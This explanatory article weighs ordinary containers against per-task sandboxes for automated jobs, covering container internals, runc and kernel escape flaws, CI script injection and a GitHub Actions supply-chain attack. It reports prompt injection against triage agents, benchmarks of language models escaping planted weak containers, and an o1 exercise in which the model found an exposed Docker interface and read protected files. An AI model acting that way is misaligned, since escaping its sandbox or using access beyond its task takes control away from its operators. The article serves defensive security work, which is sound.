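# Fixed scripts in ordinary containers and per-task sandboxes: how much isolation an automated task needs

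## Automated tasks, containers and virtual machines

An automated task is a job that a schedule or an event starts and that runs without a person approving each step. Software teams use such tasks to run tests, back up databases, publish releases and sort incoming reports. Because nobody is there to stop a mistake, engineers usually run the task in isolation, which limits what its code can reach on the machine. The lighter form of isolation is the container, a group of processes with a restricted view of a machine they share with other work. The heavier form is the virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A container is often enough for a program whose commands people wrote and reviewed beforehand. When a language model picks the commands during the run, many engineers give each task its own virtual machine or something equally strong.

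### A nightly job in two versions

Suppose the users of a software project report faults and request features by opening issues, which are posts on the project's page at a hosting service such as GitHub. The issues arrive unsorted, and every night an automated task goes through that day's issues.

Version A of this task is a fixed script, meaning that people wrote and reviewed its commands before the run and the commands do not depend on a model's choices. It compares each issue's title and text with a list of keywords and applies the matching labels. GitHub's *auto-labeler* listing offers a ready-made program of this kind. The project's maintainers write a file that pairs each label with search patterns, so that an issue containing "bug" or "bugs" gets the label "bug". GitHub's tutorial *adding labels to issues* describes an even simpler workflow, which can put the same "triage" label on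 every new issue.

Version B is an agent, a language model in a loop that chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. It reads each issue, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) to reproduce the fault on a copy of the project's code, and posts a reply. The software company Elastic publishes a similar workflow, *Issue Triage*, which starts when somebody opens an issue. It reads the issue and the related code, reproduces the reported problem where possible, and posts a comment with a root-cause analysis and suggested next steps.

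Given an issue titled "Export bug when the file name contains a space", Version A finds the word "bug" and applies the label. Version B might install the project's dependencies, create a file with a space in its name, run the export, read the error message, search the source code for the line that failed, try a second file to confirm the guess, and write up the result. No one reviewed those commands beforehand, because they didn't exist until the model produced them, and the next issue will lead to different ones.

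Many agents in use fall between A and B. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) calls issue triage the "hello world" of automated agentic workflows. Its example agent has a five-minute limit and read permission on issues, and it can only apply labels from a list of seven and post a comment. Apache's *Issue Triage Agent* runs nearly the same definition every weekday afternoon. The triage agent in GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) runs several times a day and whenever issue events occur. These agents judge what an issue is about, which a keyword list does badly. But the operator fixes in advance the kinds of changes they can make, whereas version B has a shell that accepts any command.

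### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

A process is a running program, including its instructions and the memory and open files that belong to that run. Version A needs only one process, while Version B starts a new one for nearly every command. To use the disk or the network card, a process must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files, devices and processes.

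Containers work by changing what the kernel lets a process see and use. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this as operating-system virtualization, in which each application gets a separate view of the operating system and, by design, can see and affect only itself. *Use containers to Build, Share and Run your applications*, by Docker, which launched its container software in 2013, describes several containers on one machine as isolated processes that share the kernel.

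A container starts from an image, a package of the files that the application needs. For version A, these are the script, the list of patterns and any software the script needs to run. The image contains no kernel because the host machine supplies one. Chandramouli and colleagues advise developers to include only the executables and libraries that the application requires. This advice is easy to follow for version A but harder for version B, because nobody can list in advance every tool needed to reproduce an unknown fault.

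The same bulletin describes containers as disposable. Operators destroy a running container and start another from an updated image instead of repairing or upgrading it. Organizations can therefore test the exact software and configuration that will later run. Version A gets the full benefit, because the tested image contains every command the job can issue. For version B, the test covers the tools and the surrounding program but not the commands, which are new each night.

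A virtual machine has its own operating system, including the kernel. This operating system is called the guest, and the physical computer underneath is the host. The hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and, with the processor's help, keeps them apart. NIST's glossary defines a hypervisor as the component that manages the guest systems and controls the flow of instructions between them and the physical hardware. A separate NIST guideline adds that it mediates access to physical resources and provides the virtual network over which the virtual machines communicate.

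O'Reilly's *Working with Docker Containers*, a textbook chapter, notes that each virtual machine has a kernel in a separate memory space, whereas a single kernel isolates containers from one another. A program in a container sends its system calls to the kernel that every other container on the host depends on, and Microsoft does not consider that kernel a sufficient boundary when any of the workloads might be hostile. A program in a virtual machine sends its system calls to the guest's kernel and must also get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Engineers call it an escape when code inside a container or virtual machine gains access to the host.

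Engineers often run containers inside virtual machines. Microsoft offers a container wrapped in a very light virtual machine, and GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of how the company secures its agent workflows, describes an agent in a container that runs inside a virtual machine. An operator therefore learns little from the word "container" alone about what separates a task from the host. An ordinary container is one that shares the host's kernel, as Docker's do by default. A per-task sandbox is an environment with a stronger boundary than an ordinary container, which the operator creates for one task and destroys afterwards.

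### Three questions about a task

How much isolation a task needs depends mostly on who chooses its next command, who can write the data it reads, and what its credentials give it access to.

In version A, the script's developers chose every command before the first run, whereas in version B the model chooses the commands. Willison (2025) explains in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that the model requests an action, the program around it carries out the action and returns the result, and the model continues until it meets a stopping condition. A model-chosen action is any command or tool call that the model selects in this way.

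Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A script that sends each issue to a model, gets back one word and applies the matching label is a workflow, even though the label depends on the model. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where developers cannot predict the number of steps or write down a fixed path. Reproducing a stranger's bug is a fair example. But if a team cannot write down the path, it cannot review it either, and version A relies on that review.

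In both versions, the same people write the input. On a public project, almost anyone can open an issue, so the text is untrusted content. This term covers any input that someone the operator doesn't trust can write, including emails, web pages and uploaded files. GitHub has a setting, lockdown mode, that keeps content from users without write access to the project away from an agent. Issues from those users are most of what a triage job is meant to handle, and GitHub describes public issue triage as one of the rare cases where a maintainer might switch the setting off.

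The same issue text can have different consequences in the two versions. In version A, a stranger who knows the keyword list can get an issue mislabeled, but can do little else if the script handles text correctly. In version B, the issue is part of the input the model uses to choose its next command. Text that makes a model follow its writer's instructions instead of the operator's is called a prompt injection. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists indirect prompt injection, in which the text arrives through data the model handles, among the risks specific to agents. It also lists the risk that a model may do harm without being compromised, for instance by meeting its goal literally in a way nobody intended. Restricting an agent to text from trusted colleagues therefore protects against prompt injection but not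 against this second risk.

A credential is a key, token or password that identifies the requester to a service and so determines what the service will allow. The formal definitions in NIST's *credential* entry mostly describe a record that binds an identity to something its owner holds. A real credential works on a live account or system. Version A needs a token that can read issues and set labels. Version B needs permission to post replies and, in most set-ups, a token for the service that runs the model. Elastic's example file gives its whole workflow read access to the code, write access to issues, discussions and pull requests (proposed changes to the code), and one secret, a token for GitHub's Copilot. The job's only declared output is a comment. According to a remark in the file, some of the extra access is there because the tool that compiles the workflow requires the pull-request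 permission before it will allow comments. The model itself doesn't have to receive these permissions. In the pattern that GitHub's *issue ops* documents, the job that runs the model has no write permission and a separate mechanism posts the response.

The answers vary independently of each other, as a few variants of the nightly job show.

| Variant | Who chooses the next command | Who can write what it reads | What its credentials open |
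|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | The script's authors | Anyone who can open an issue | Labels on this project |
| Version A with an administrator's token | The script's authors | Anyone who can open an issue | Everything the administrator controls |
| Version B | The model | Anyone who can open an issue | Replies on this project, and the model service |
| Version B on a private project | The model | Staff | Replies on this project, and the model service |

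The administrator's token does no harm as long as the script works as intended, but it increases the potential loss if the script has a flaw. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything a task could damage or disclose if it went wrong. By default, everything in a job on GitHub's automation service runs in one trust domain, so each component can reach whatever the others can. GitHub considers this useful for deterministic automation, because it makes programs fast and easy to combine, but hazardous once an untrusted agent joins them, because the blast radius then includes the whole trust domain.

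### The machine and the accounts beyond it

A task that goes wrong can damage the host and the other tasks running there. For the nightly job, the host might be a build server that also compiles releases and keeps the backups. The task can also damage outside accounts it can reach over the network, such as the project's page, a cloud account or a mailbox. NIST's request makes a similar distinction by limiting its scope to agents that can change "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent system.

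A sandbox protects mainly the host. Suppose version B runs in its own virtual machine, and a prompt injection in an issue leads the agent to post an insulting reply under every open issue. The hypervisor keeps the agent inside the virtual machine, the operator destroys the machine at the end of the run, and the build server is untouched. The replies stay on the project's page, because the agent posted them with a valid token over a connection it needs for its ordinary work. Withholding every secret from the agent does not fully solve this either. GitHub observes that an agent without secrets can still flood a repository with pointless issues and pull requests, or put objectionable links in them, as long as its output can reach the project.

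Version B could instead run in an ordinary container with no credentials or network connection, and save its findings to a file for a maintainer to read in the morning. It would then have no outside account to misuse, but it would still run commands the model chooses on a kernel it shares with the build server's other tasks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) classifies isolation for its tests of agents along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code, host isolation prevents the model from escaping or compromising the machine, and network isolation controls its interactions with external systems. A virtual machine mainly strengthens host isolation, so an operator who adds one without changing the other two has done little to protect the mailbox or the cloud account.

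When tasks share a machine, an escape to the host can also expose outside accounts. GitHub notes that its automation machines, by default, keep tokens in environment variables and configuration files that every process there can see. If the build server stores the release job's signing key in the same way, an escape from version B's container could give the agent access to that key, even though the operator never gave it to the agent. In that case, strong isolation of the host also protects the outside accounts that neighbouring tasks use, but not the account whose token version B itself holds.

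## How an ordinary container isolates a task, and how it fails

Whether a command from version B can reach the release job's signing key depends on how well the build server's kernel keeps containers apart. VMware describes a container as a combination of several kernel settings, which a program called a container runtime applies each time a container starts. iVision, a consultancy, says that container products all package the same kernel controls. The choice between Docker and a rival therefore matters less than which of those controls the operator has turned on.

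### From image to running process

When the nightly schedule starts version A, Docker unpacks the image and leaves the low-level set-up to runc, a runtime that many container products use. runc normally runs as root, the administrator account, which Linux exempts from most permission checks.

runc first creates namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own copy of something that every process on the machine would otherwise share. MITRE's *MID-015*, an entry in a catalogue of protections for embedded devices, lists the filesystem, the network, and the numbering of processes and users among the things the kernel can separate in this way. Inside its container, version A finds the image's files instead of the build server's disk, and a process list with only itself on it. The backup job runs on the same kernel at the same moment, but the script has no number to refer to it by, so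 it can't inspect or stop it.

A user namespace maps root inside the container to an ordinary account on the host. Docker doesn't create one unless the operator enables it, so by default root inside the container has the same user ID as root on the host, and only the other restrictions limit it. Several of the flaws described below depend on this default.

Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much of the machine a container can use. An example configuration from Xebia, another consultancy, caps a container at 256 megabytes of memory, one processor and 100 processes. Suppose version B tries to reproduce a fault with a test that keeps starting copies of itself. The test fails when it reaches the process limit, and the backup keeps running. Disk space needs a separate limit. The operator guidelines for containerd, a program that manages images and containers, recommend a storage quota because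 unpacked images accumulate on the host and can fill its disk.

Two further controls restrict what a process can do through the kernel. The first is capabilities, the units into which Linux divides root's powers. One capability allows a process to mount a disk, another to load new code into the kernel, and another to read any file regardless of its permissions. Docker withholds the most dangerous capabilities by default. The second control is seccomp, which has the kernel check each system call against a list before acting on it and reject any call the list forbids. MITRE recommends such filters because a process that can reach fewer kernel interfaces has fewer opportunities to break out.

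Many hosts also use a security module such as AppArmor or SELinux, which attaches a profile or label to the container's processes and checks each file access against the rules for that profile or label. After applying all these restrictions, runc starts the script, which runs as an ordinary host process subject to them.

### One kernel behind every container

Version A makes a system call to open the file that lists its keywords. The seccomp filter allows the call because almost every program needs to open files. The host's kernel then looks up the path in the container's filesystem, checks the permissions, and fetches the contents from disk. The kernel runs the same code when the backup job opens a file, and it keeps its records for both jobs in the same memory.

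A seccomp filter therefore limits which system calls a process can make, but it doesn't fix the kernel code behind the calls it allows. If that code has a bug, a process in a container can trigger it as easily as a process outside. According to Microsoft, an attacker who compromises the kernel also compromises every container that shares it. MITRE considers containers a weaker form of isolation than virtual machines because a kernel generally has a larger attack surface than a hypervisor.

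How strictly an operator can filter system calls depends on the task. Version A makes the same few kinds of system call every night, so its developers could record them and forbid the rest. Version B may need a compiler, a package manager and the project's whole test suite, and a filter strict enough to improve isolation meaningfully would probably break some of them.

Containers fail mainly because the operator configured them badly or because the runtime or the kernel has a bug. In each case, the attacker normally starts with code running inside the container. A fixed script runs an attacker's code only after some earlier failure, such as a malicious library in the image. But an agent with a shell runs code as part of its normal work, so a prompt injection may be enough to let an attacker choose what it runs.

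In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found that language models escaped from containers with deliberately planted weaknesses. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at least once on every task. These results do not show whether models can escape a patched, correctly configured container. According to *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, AISI's summary of the first round of tests, every successful escape in that round used a flaw that was already public.

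### Misconfiguration

Some settings remove the isolation, and operators usually choose them for convenience. Privileged mode gives the container every capability and access to the host's devices, including its disks. Operators turn it on when a program fails because it lacks a permission and they don't know which one.

The Docker control socket is a file through which programs send commands to the Docker service on the host. A build job that needs to create images often has this socket mounted in its container. The Docker service runs as root by default, so code that can write to the socket can tell the service to start a second container with the host's disk attached.

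An operator can also mount a host directory inside the container. A read-only folder of test data does little harm, but a writable mount of the host's configuration directory lets code in the container change which programs the host runs and under which account.

Marchand and colleagues estimate that a security professional who knows container escapes would need less than ten minutes to get out through any of these three mistakes. They estimate about ten minutes for a container that shares the host's process list and has permission to inspect other processes, and 20 to 30 minutes for one with a single broad administrative capability. None of these escapes requires a bug, because the configuration permits them, so updating the kernel or Docker doesn't help.

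Agents have also found such openings outside the benchmark. Marchand and colleagues describe a case from OpenAI's 2024 documentation of its o1 model. During a security exercise, the model scanned the network, found a Docker control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start containers and read protected files.

To prevent misconfiguration, someone has to check the settings and keep checking them as they change. Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone (2017), in the draft *Application Container Security Guide* for NIST, recommend a written standard for each runtime's configuration and tools that continuously compare the running containers with it. A reviewer can read version A's start-up command along with the script. Version B's command is just as easy to review, but a mistake in it has worse consequences because the agent explores its surroundings as part of its work.

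### Bugs in the container runtime

While setting up a container, runc uses the host's privileges to handle files from the image. Most of its serious flaws let an attacker arrange those files so that runc does something on the host that the container itself could not do.

A flaw disclosed in February 2019 let a malicious container overwrite the runc program on the host, so the attacker's code ran as root the next time anyone started a container. Because of a flaw from 2024, runc left a reference to a host directory open as the container started, and code inside the container could use it to reach the host's files. Marchand and colleagues estimate that a professional would need half an hour to an hour to exploit the older flaw on an unpatched host, and about half an hour to exploit the newer one.

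On 5 November 2025 a runc maintainer published three more flaws, all of high severity. Sarai (2025) explains in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that each flaw lets an attacker bypass runc's protection of a special directory through which programs read and change kernel settings, and can lead to full control of the host. Two affected every known version of runc. The maintainers released fixes in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3.

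These three attacks require a container that starts with a custom arrangement of mounted files, so running code in an existing container is not enough. An attacker can supply that arrangement through a malicious image or through a Dockerfile, the recipe from which Docker builds an image. Sarai states that operators who run no images from unknown or unverified sources are safe from these attacks. Version A meets that condition because it starts every night from the same reviewed image. Version B meets it only if the agent can't build or start containers itself. If the agent reproduces a fault by building a Dockerfile that a stranger attached to an issue, and does so on the build server's own Docker service, the stranger can supply the mount arrangement the attacks need.

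The usual defences work better against some of the advisory's three flaws than others. Running the container's processes as a non-root user stops two of them, because the kernel's ordinary file permissions then forbid the dangerous write. A user namespace that leaves out the host's root account stops the same two. In the remaining flaw, runc itself performs the write, so the permissions of the container's user don't matter. The best protection against that flaw is a rootless set-up, in which runc runs without root's privileges. Sarai expects this to block most of the harmful writes.

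Security modules protect less well against these flaws. AppArmor's default profile would block one and SELinux's default policy would block another, but the flaw in runc's own writes lets an attacker bypass the labels both modules depend on. Operators therefore couldn't rely on AppArmor as an independent second barrier.

Switching to another runtime would not have avoided the problem. Sarai describes the flaws as very easy mistakes to make and reports that two alternatives, crun and youki, had similar ones. LXC, an older container system, also appeared to have some similar bugs. Its developers consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure, so they don't count escapes from such containers as security issues.

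The runc advisory of 13 June 2026, *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026), describes a much smaller problem, in which a malicious image could make runc delete host files with one particular name or create a few fixed links in a host directory. Sarai rates the severity at 3.3 out of 10. The attack does not work under Docker, which puts a protective layer over the affected part of the image, but it does under Podman and containerd. Versions 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3 fix the flaw.

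### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel bug can let an attacker take over the host even if the operator has made no mistake and the image isn't malicious. Running code in the container under an ordinary account may be enough. Two well-known bugs of this kind, Dirty COW (2016) and Dirty Pipe (2022), let a process change files it only had permission to read.

The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), dated 30 April, describes another flaw of this kind, which affects most versions of Linux and dates back to a 2017 kernel release. (LPE stands for local privilege escalation, in which an ordinary user gains root's powers.) A researcher at the security company Theori found it using AI-assisted analysis. The bug is in how the kernel handles the page cache, the copies of recently used files that it keeps in memory. An unprivileged user can overwrite four bytes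 in the cached copy of any file that the user can read. All processes share this cache, so a change made inside a container can affect programs outside it. The university advised administrators to patch shared hosts and container hosts first.

A related pair of flaws, Dirty Frag, became public on 7 May. The security company Averlon reports that attack code was available before the patches because somebody broke the agreement to keep the flaws secret. The University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* (2026) records that most Linux distributions still had no official patch on 8 May. The attack works reliably and doesn't crash the kernel. It also works on machines where administrators have already disabled an individual kernel component as a precaution.

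Averlon, a security vendor with an interest in the matter, says that code in an unprivileged container with standard security settings can use these flaws to take over the host. It also says that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists Copy Fail among the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The two universities also treat container escape as a real possibility.

For a few days in May, then, an operator could configure every container correctly, install every available update, and still run a kernel that hostile code inside a container could take over. In InfoQ (2026), researchers at the security company Sysdig advise defenders to assume that any foothold on an unpatched Linux machine can quickly become root access. In the same article, Ellis, of the security company Bugcrowd, lists shared clusters and self-hosted build machines among the systems most exposed to Copy Fail.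 The build server in the nightly example is a self-hosted build machine.

Operators defend against a known kernel bug by patching the host and restarting it on the new kernel. A seccomp filter helps if it blocks the system call that leads to the bug. Against an unpublished bug, the operator can only keep hostile code off the shared kernel, either by running only trusted code there or by giving the task its own kernel. Hypervisors also have bugs. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists Januscape, an escape from KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, alongside Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and several other kernel flaws of 2026.

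### What Microsoft, NIST and the NCSC recommend

Microsoft does not consider a shared kernel "a sufficient security boundary" in what it calls hostile multi-tenant environments, where several workloads share a machine and at least one of them cannot be trusted. In these environments, it requires a dedicated virtual machine around each container. It acknowledges that AppArmor and similar measures make an attack less likely, but says they do not guarantee protection.

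Microsoft therefore treats a flaw that lets a process with administrator rights escape from an ordinary Windows container as a non-security bug, and fixes it on its normal schedule. Only an escape by a process without those rights can qualify as a security matter.

In a draft NIST guide of April 2017, Souppaya and colleagues tell organizations to "only run containers of a single sensitivity level on a single host OS kernel". They think most runtimes isolate containers effectively, and they present grouping them this way as an additional layer of defence that makes it harder for an attacker to move from one group to another. NIST (2017) announced the final version, Special Publication 800-190, on 25 September of that year.

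The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) appears to take the strictest view. Marchand and colleagues report that it considers the kernel-based separation in standard container runtimes generally too weak to serve as a strong security boundary on its own. By their account, the NCSC treats isolation by a hypervisor as the bare minimum and says a container inside the virtual machine should then remove unnecessary network access and other privileges. They cite the NCSC's 2022 cloud guidance and its container guidance, which LexisNexis (2024) dates to 2 February 2024.

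Other guidance is less strict and leaves more to the operator's judgement. *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (raesene, 2022) reproduces a payment-card industry best practice, which is to consider hypervisor-level isolation or a dedicated sandbox for workloads identified as high-risk. containerd's guidelines recommend a sandboxed runtime, such as gVisor or one based on virtual machines, for untrusted workloads.

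If a team trusts everything on its build server, Microsoft's rule allows version A of the nightly job to stay there in an ordinary container. Under the NIST draft, version A should probably move away from the release job, whose signing key is far more sensitive than permission to label issues. Version B runs commands that a stranger's text can influence, so it meets Microsoft's definition of a workload that cannot be trusted. Marchand and colleagues similarly advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default for agents in general.

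The NCSC's minimum, as reported, does not specify what the hypervisor should separate. A rented cloud server is usually already a virtual machine. Its hypervisor protects the provider's other customers from the agent in version B, but the release job on the same server still shares a kernel with that agent.

### The settings of a hardened container

An operator can still limit much of what code can do if it turns hostile inside an ordinary container. Xebia combines most of the relevant settings in a single Docker command. These settings have almost no effect on speed, but some of them conflict with what version B has to do.

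| Setting | What it removes | Fit with the nightly job |
|---|---|---|
| Non-root user, with no way to gain new privileges | Root's permission to write to protected kernel settings and system files | Suits version A; version B may need root to install system packages |
| All capabilities dropped | Mounting disks, loading code into the kernel, reading files regardless of permissions | Suits version A; version B may need a few back |
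| Read-only filesystem with a small temporary area | Changing installed programs or leaving altered ones behind | Suits version A; version B needs a writable folder for code and dependencies |
| No control socket and no writable host directories | Giving orders to the Docker service and editing the host's files | Suits both, unless version B has to build images |
| No network unless needed | Contact with the host's services, neighbouring containers and outside systems | Both need GitHub; version B also needs the model service and package downloads |

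The temporary area in Xebia's example holds 64 megabytes, and the kernel blocks the execution of program files stored there. This would not affect Version A, which only reads issues and sets labels. Version B could not compile the project and run the result under that restriction. Its operator can give it a larger writable folder and delete the folder after each run, which at least keeps one night's changes out of the next night's job.

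Operators who focus on the kernel can easily overlook the network. While Marchand and colleagues were developing their tests, models twice reached the surrounding machine without exploiting the container, by connecting over the network and logging in with publicly known default credentials. Xebia's otherwise strict command leaves the container on Docker's standard network, which may allow such a connection. A task that works only on local files can run with networking switched off. Version A needs the network to fetch issues and send back labels, but it doesn't need to connect to the build server itself or to any site other than GitHub.

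## When a fixed script is safe in an ordinary container

Every container escape described so far begins with an attacker's code already running inside the container. If a script never runs such code, nobody gets the chance to attack the kernel it shares with the host, and an ordinary container is enough. This argument rests on four premises:

1. The script's authors fixed its commands before any input arrived.
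2. The script handles input only as data, so nothing in the input can become a command.
3. The script's dependencies, meaning the outside code it relies on, do not change without review.
4. The script's privileges are no wider than its job.

A fixed script runs no hostile code as long as its commands, input handling and dependencies are sound. If one of them fails, narrow privileges limit the damage.

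All four premises have proved false on real projects. Most of the known cases come from continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds and tests a project's code whenever somebody proposes a change. CI jobs are usually fixed scripts. On GitHub, developers list the steps in a workflow file, which they can review like the rest of their code.

### Fixed commands that start a stranger's program

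Anyone can copy a public project on GitHub, change the copy (called a fork) and offer the changes back as a pull request. A CI job then typically downloads the changed code and runs its tests. The maintainers reviewed the command that starts the tests, and it is the same every time, but the tests are files in the fork, so the command runs a program that a stranger wrote. A build file or an installation script can also contain a stranger's code. The premise about fixed commands therefore has to cover every program the script starts as well as the script itself.

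GitHub limits the damage from such jobs when they use the usual trigger, pull_request. GitHub's *Compromised runners* explains that a workflow started this way from a fork has read-only permissions and no access to secrets. Some jobs need more access, such as a coverage report that depends on a private package registry. For these, GitHub offers pull_request_target, which runs the workflow with the main project's token, secrets and cache. GitHub (2026) describes it as one of the most commonly misused triggers on its CI service. If a workflow with this trigger also runs the contributor's code, the contributor gets those privileges. Engineers call this mistake a "pwn request". Attackers exploited it against Nx, a software build tool, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026).

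GitHub has since made this mistake harder to make. *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that from 8 December 2025 the trigger would always take the workflow file from the project's default branch, which stops outdated and possibly vulnerable copies on other branches from running. In June 2026 GitHub released version 7 of checkout, the component that downloads a project's code. This version blocks the download of a fork's code in the most common dangerous set-ups. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that many of GitHub's changes between March and July 2026 altered defaults instead of adding options, so they also help maintainers who never read the guidance.

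GitHub lists gaps in the new check. A workflow can still download the contributor's code with a direct git command, start from a different event such as a comment on an issue, or fetch code from an unrelated repository. Maintainers can also switch the check off. Administrators who want a firmer rule can use a GitHub policy, now generally available, that controls who may start workflows and which events may trigger them.

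A job that tests outside code is closer to version B of the nightly job than to version A, because strangers can decide what runs. It needs a disposable machine that holds no secrets.

### Text that turns into a command

A script can also run a stranger's commands without downloading any program, if it pastes the stranger's text into a line that the shell will execute. GitHub's *Script injections* shows the mistake in a workflow that checks whether the title of a pull request begins with a certain word:

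```yaml
run: |
  title="${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
  if [[ $title =~ ^octocat ]]; then
```

GitHub's software replaces the expression in double braces with the actual title, writes the result to a temporary script, and starts the shell. The shell cannot distinguish the text the maintainers wrote from the text that came from the title. If the title contains a quotation mark in the right place, it ends the quoted text early and the shell treats what follows as commands.

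GitHub recommends putting the title in an environment variable, a named value that the system hands to a program when it starts:

```yaml
env:
  TITLE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}
run: |
  if [[ "$TITLE" =~ ^octocat ]]; then
```

Here the script is complete before the shell looks up the title, so the shell only compares the title's characters with the pattern, whatever they are. The double quotes around the variable are a general precaution that keeps the shell from splitting the text at spaces. GitHub's first recommendation is to pass the title as an argument to a small JavaScript program instead of using a shell script. But GitHub (2023) warned that developers who paste the braces expression into JavaScript code create the same weakness.

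Besides titles, GitHub lists the bodies of issues, labels, email addresses and the names of branches (parallel lines of work in a repository) as sources of such text. Anyone who opens a pull request from a fork chooses the branch name, though many developers would not think of it as something a stranger writes, and the rules for branch names allow enough punctuation for an attack. *CVE-2023-49291 and More* (2024) describes this flaw in tj-actions/branch-names, a component that other projects could add to their workflows. Its code put the branch name into a shell command without cleaning it first. A project that used the component could therefore have the flaw even if nobody on its team had written the unsafe line.

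An injected command can give attackers every secret the workflow uses and the job's temporary token for the repository, which GitHub says may let them change the code. The read-only protection for forks doesn't apply to workflows that start when somebody opens or comments on an issue, so an issue labeller may be more exposed than a test job. Attackers have also automated the search for such mistakes. Datadog Security Labs describes hackerbot-claw, an AI-powered campaign that exploited untrusted input in workflows and ran code in more than half of the repositories it targeted.

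These attacks work because the victim's script treats data as code, not because a model follows instructions in the text. A developer can fix the script by changing a few lines, after which the title can't run as a command, however it is worded.

### Files that exploit the program reading them

A script that never builds a command from its input can still run an attacker's code if the program that reads the input has a memory bug. Suppose the maintainers extend version A to make a thumbnail of every screenshot users attach to an issue. The script passes each file to an image library, and many such libraries contain code in C or C++, languages that don't automatically check whether a program stays within the memory it has reserved.

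An image file contains its width and height, and the library reserves memory for that many pixels. If the library miscalculates the size for unusual values and reserves too little, it writes the remaining pixels over neighbouring memory, which may hold the location of the program's next instruction. An attacker can then use a carefully prepared file to take control of the process. Programs that unpack archives have the same risk, since an archive also specifies the size and arrangement of its contents.

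Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline from the open-source project behind Chrome, explains why such bugs are common. Turning a stream of bytes into a structured object is hard to do correctly, and the risk grows when the code takes different paths depending on the bytes it reads. A function that performs the same arithmetic on any input, such as the SHA-256 hash, is less likely to have these bugs than an image parser, whose path depends on its input at almost every step.

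The guideline, which Willison, in *Chromium Docs*, dates to 2019, tells developers to combine at most two of three properties in one piece of code:

- untrustworthy input
- an unsafe implementation language
- high privilege

The Chrome security team generally refuses to approve a change that has all three. Developers can comply by using a memory-safe language, such as Rust or JavaScript, or by moving the risky code into a process with fewer privileges. Meta later adapted the idea into a rule for agents.

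The rule works well as a test for automated tasks that parse files, with two cautions. First, the implementation language is the parser's, so a Python script that hands its screenshots to a C library has an unsafe implementation language even though Python is memory-safe. Second, Chromium's examples of low-privilege processes are tightly confined and either display a single website or do one small service for the browser. A default Docker container with a network connection and a working token has far more freedom, so it is safer to count it as high privilege.

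By that standard, the preview-making version of the nightly job has all three properties. The job could use an image library written in a memory-safe language. It could also run as two processes, one that makes the previews with no token or network access and one that sets the labels and never opens the files. With the hardened settings described earlier, the first process would come close to meeting Chromium's requirement, though it would still share the host's kernel. If neither change is practical, the previews should be made in a stronger sandbox.

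The rule covers memory bugs, so passing it does not show that a script handles input as data. The unsafe title check above would execute a stranger's commands even in a memory-safe shell. An unpacking script written in a memory-safe language can also cause harm if it accepts file names that point outside the intended folder.

### Dependencies that change between runs

A script that a team has reviewed can later run different code even if nobody edits the script. GitHub workflows, for example, often call actions, which are reusable steps that other people maintain. A workflow usually specifies an action's version with a tag, such as "v4". The action's maintainer normally moves the tag to each new release so that users receive fixes automatically, but an attacker who gains write access to the action can move it too.

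This happened in March 2025 to tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists which files a proposed change touches. Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reports that over 23,000 repositories used it. On 14 March an attacker added malicious code to the action and redirected all 361 existing tags to it (Esler, 2025, *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*). From then on, any workflow that referenced the action by tag ran the attacker's code. The code searched the CI machine's memory for secrets and printed them in the job's log, which anyone can read on public projects. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) lists access keys, GitHub tokens, tokens for the npm package registry and private RSA keys among the exposed secrets.

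The attacker had got into tj-actions through a dependency. The tj-actions workflow used another action from the same organization, and that action relied on reviewdog/action-setup, which the attacker had already compromised. When the workflow ran, it leaked a token with write access to tj-actions. Unit 42 later traced the campaign through another group of projects, SpotBugs, back to November 2024. The first known target was the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and the wider attack began less than two hours after the attacker obtained a token for one of Coinbase's public repositories.

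Only a small share of the repositories that used the action leaked secrets. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports that the security company Endor Labs counted 5,416 repositories that referred to the action, of which 614 ran the affected workflow in the relevant period and 218 leaked secrets. GitGuardian, another security company, found signs of exploitation in 276 of 1,104 runs. Most of the leaked secrets were GitHub tokens that expire within 24 hours, according to SC Media, but some repositories also leaked credentials for Docker, npm and Amazon's cloud. The security company StepSecurity noticed the attack on the day it began. An attack that was harder to notice could have collected much more, since SecurityWeek reports an estimate that nearly 160,000 projects depended on the reviewdog action at the third level of the dependency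 tree.

Some repositories were not affected because their maintainers had pinned the action to a commit hash, a long number computed from the recorded state of the code. Moving a tag doesn't change which code a workflow runs if the workflow uses a particular hash. GitHub explains that an attacker would have to construct a different commit with the same hash to substitute other code. GitHub also advises users to check that the hash comes from the action's own repository, because GitHub can display a commit from a fork as if it belonged to the original project. The attackers used this to hide malicious code in reviewdog.

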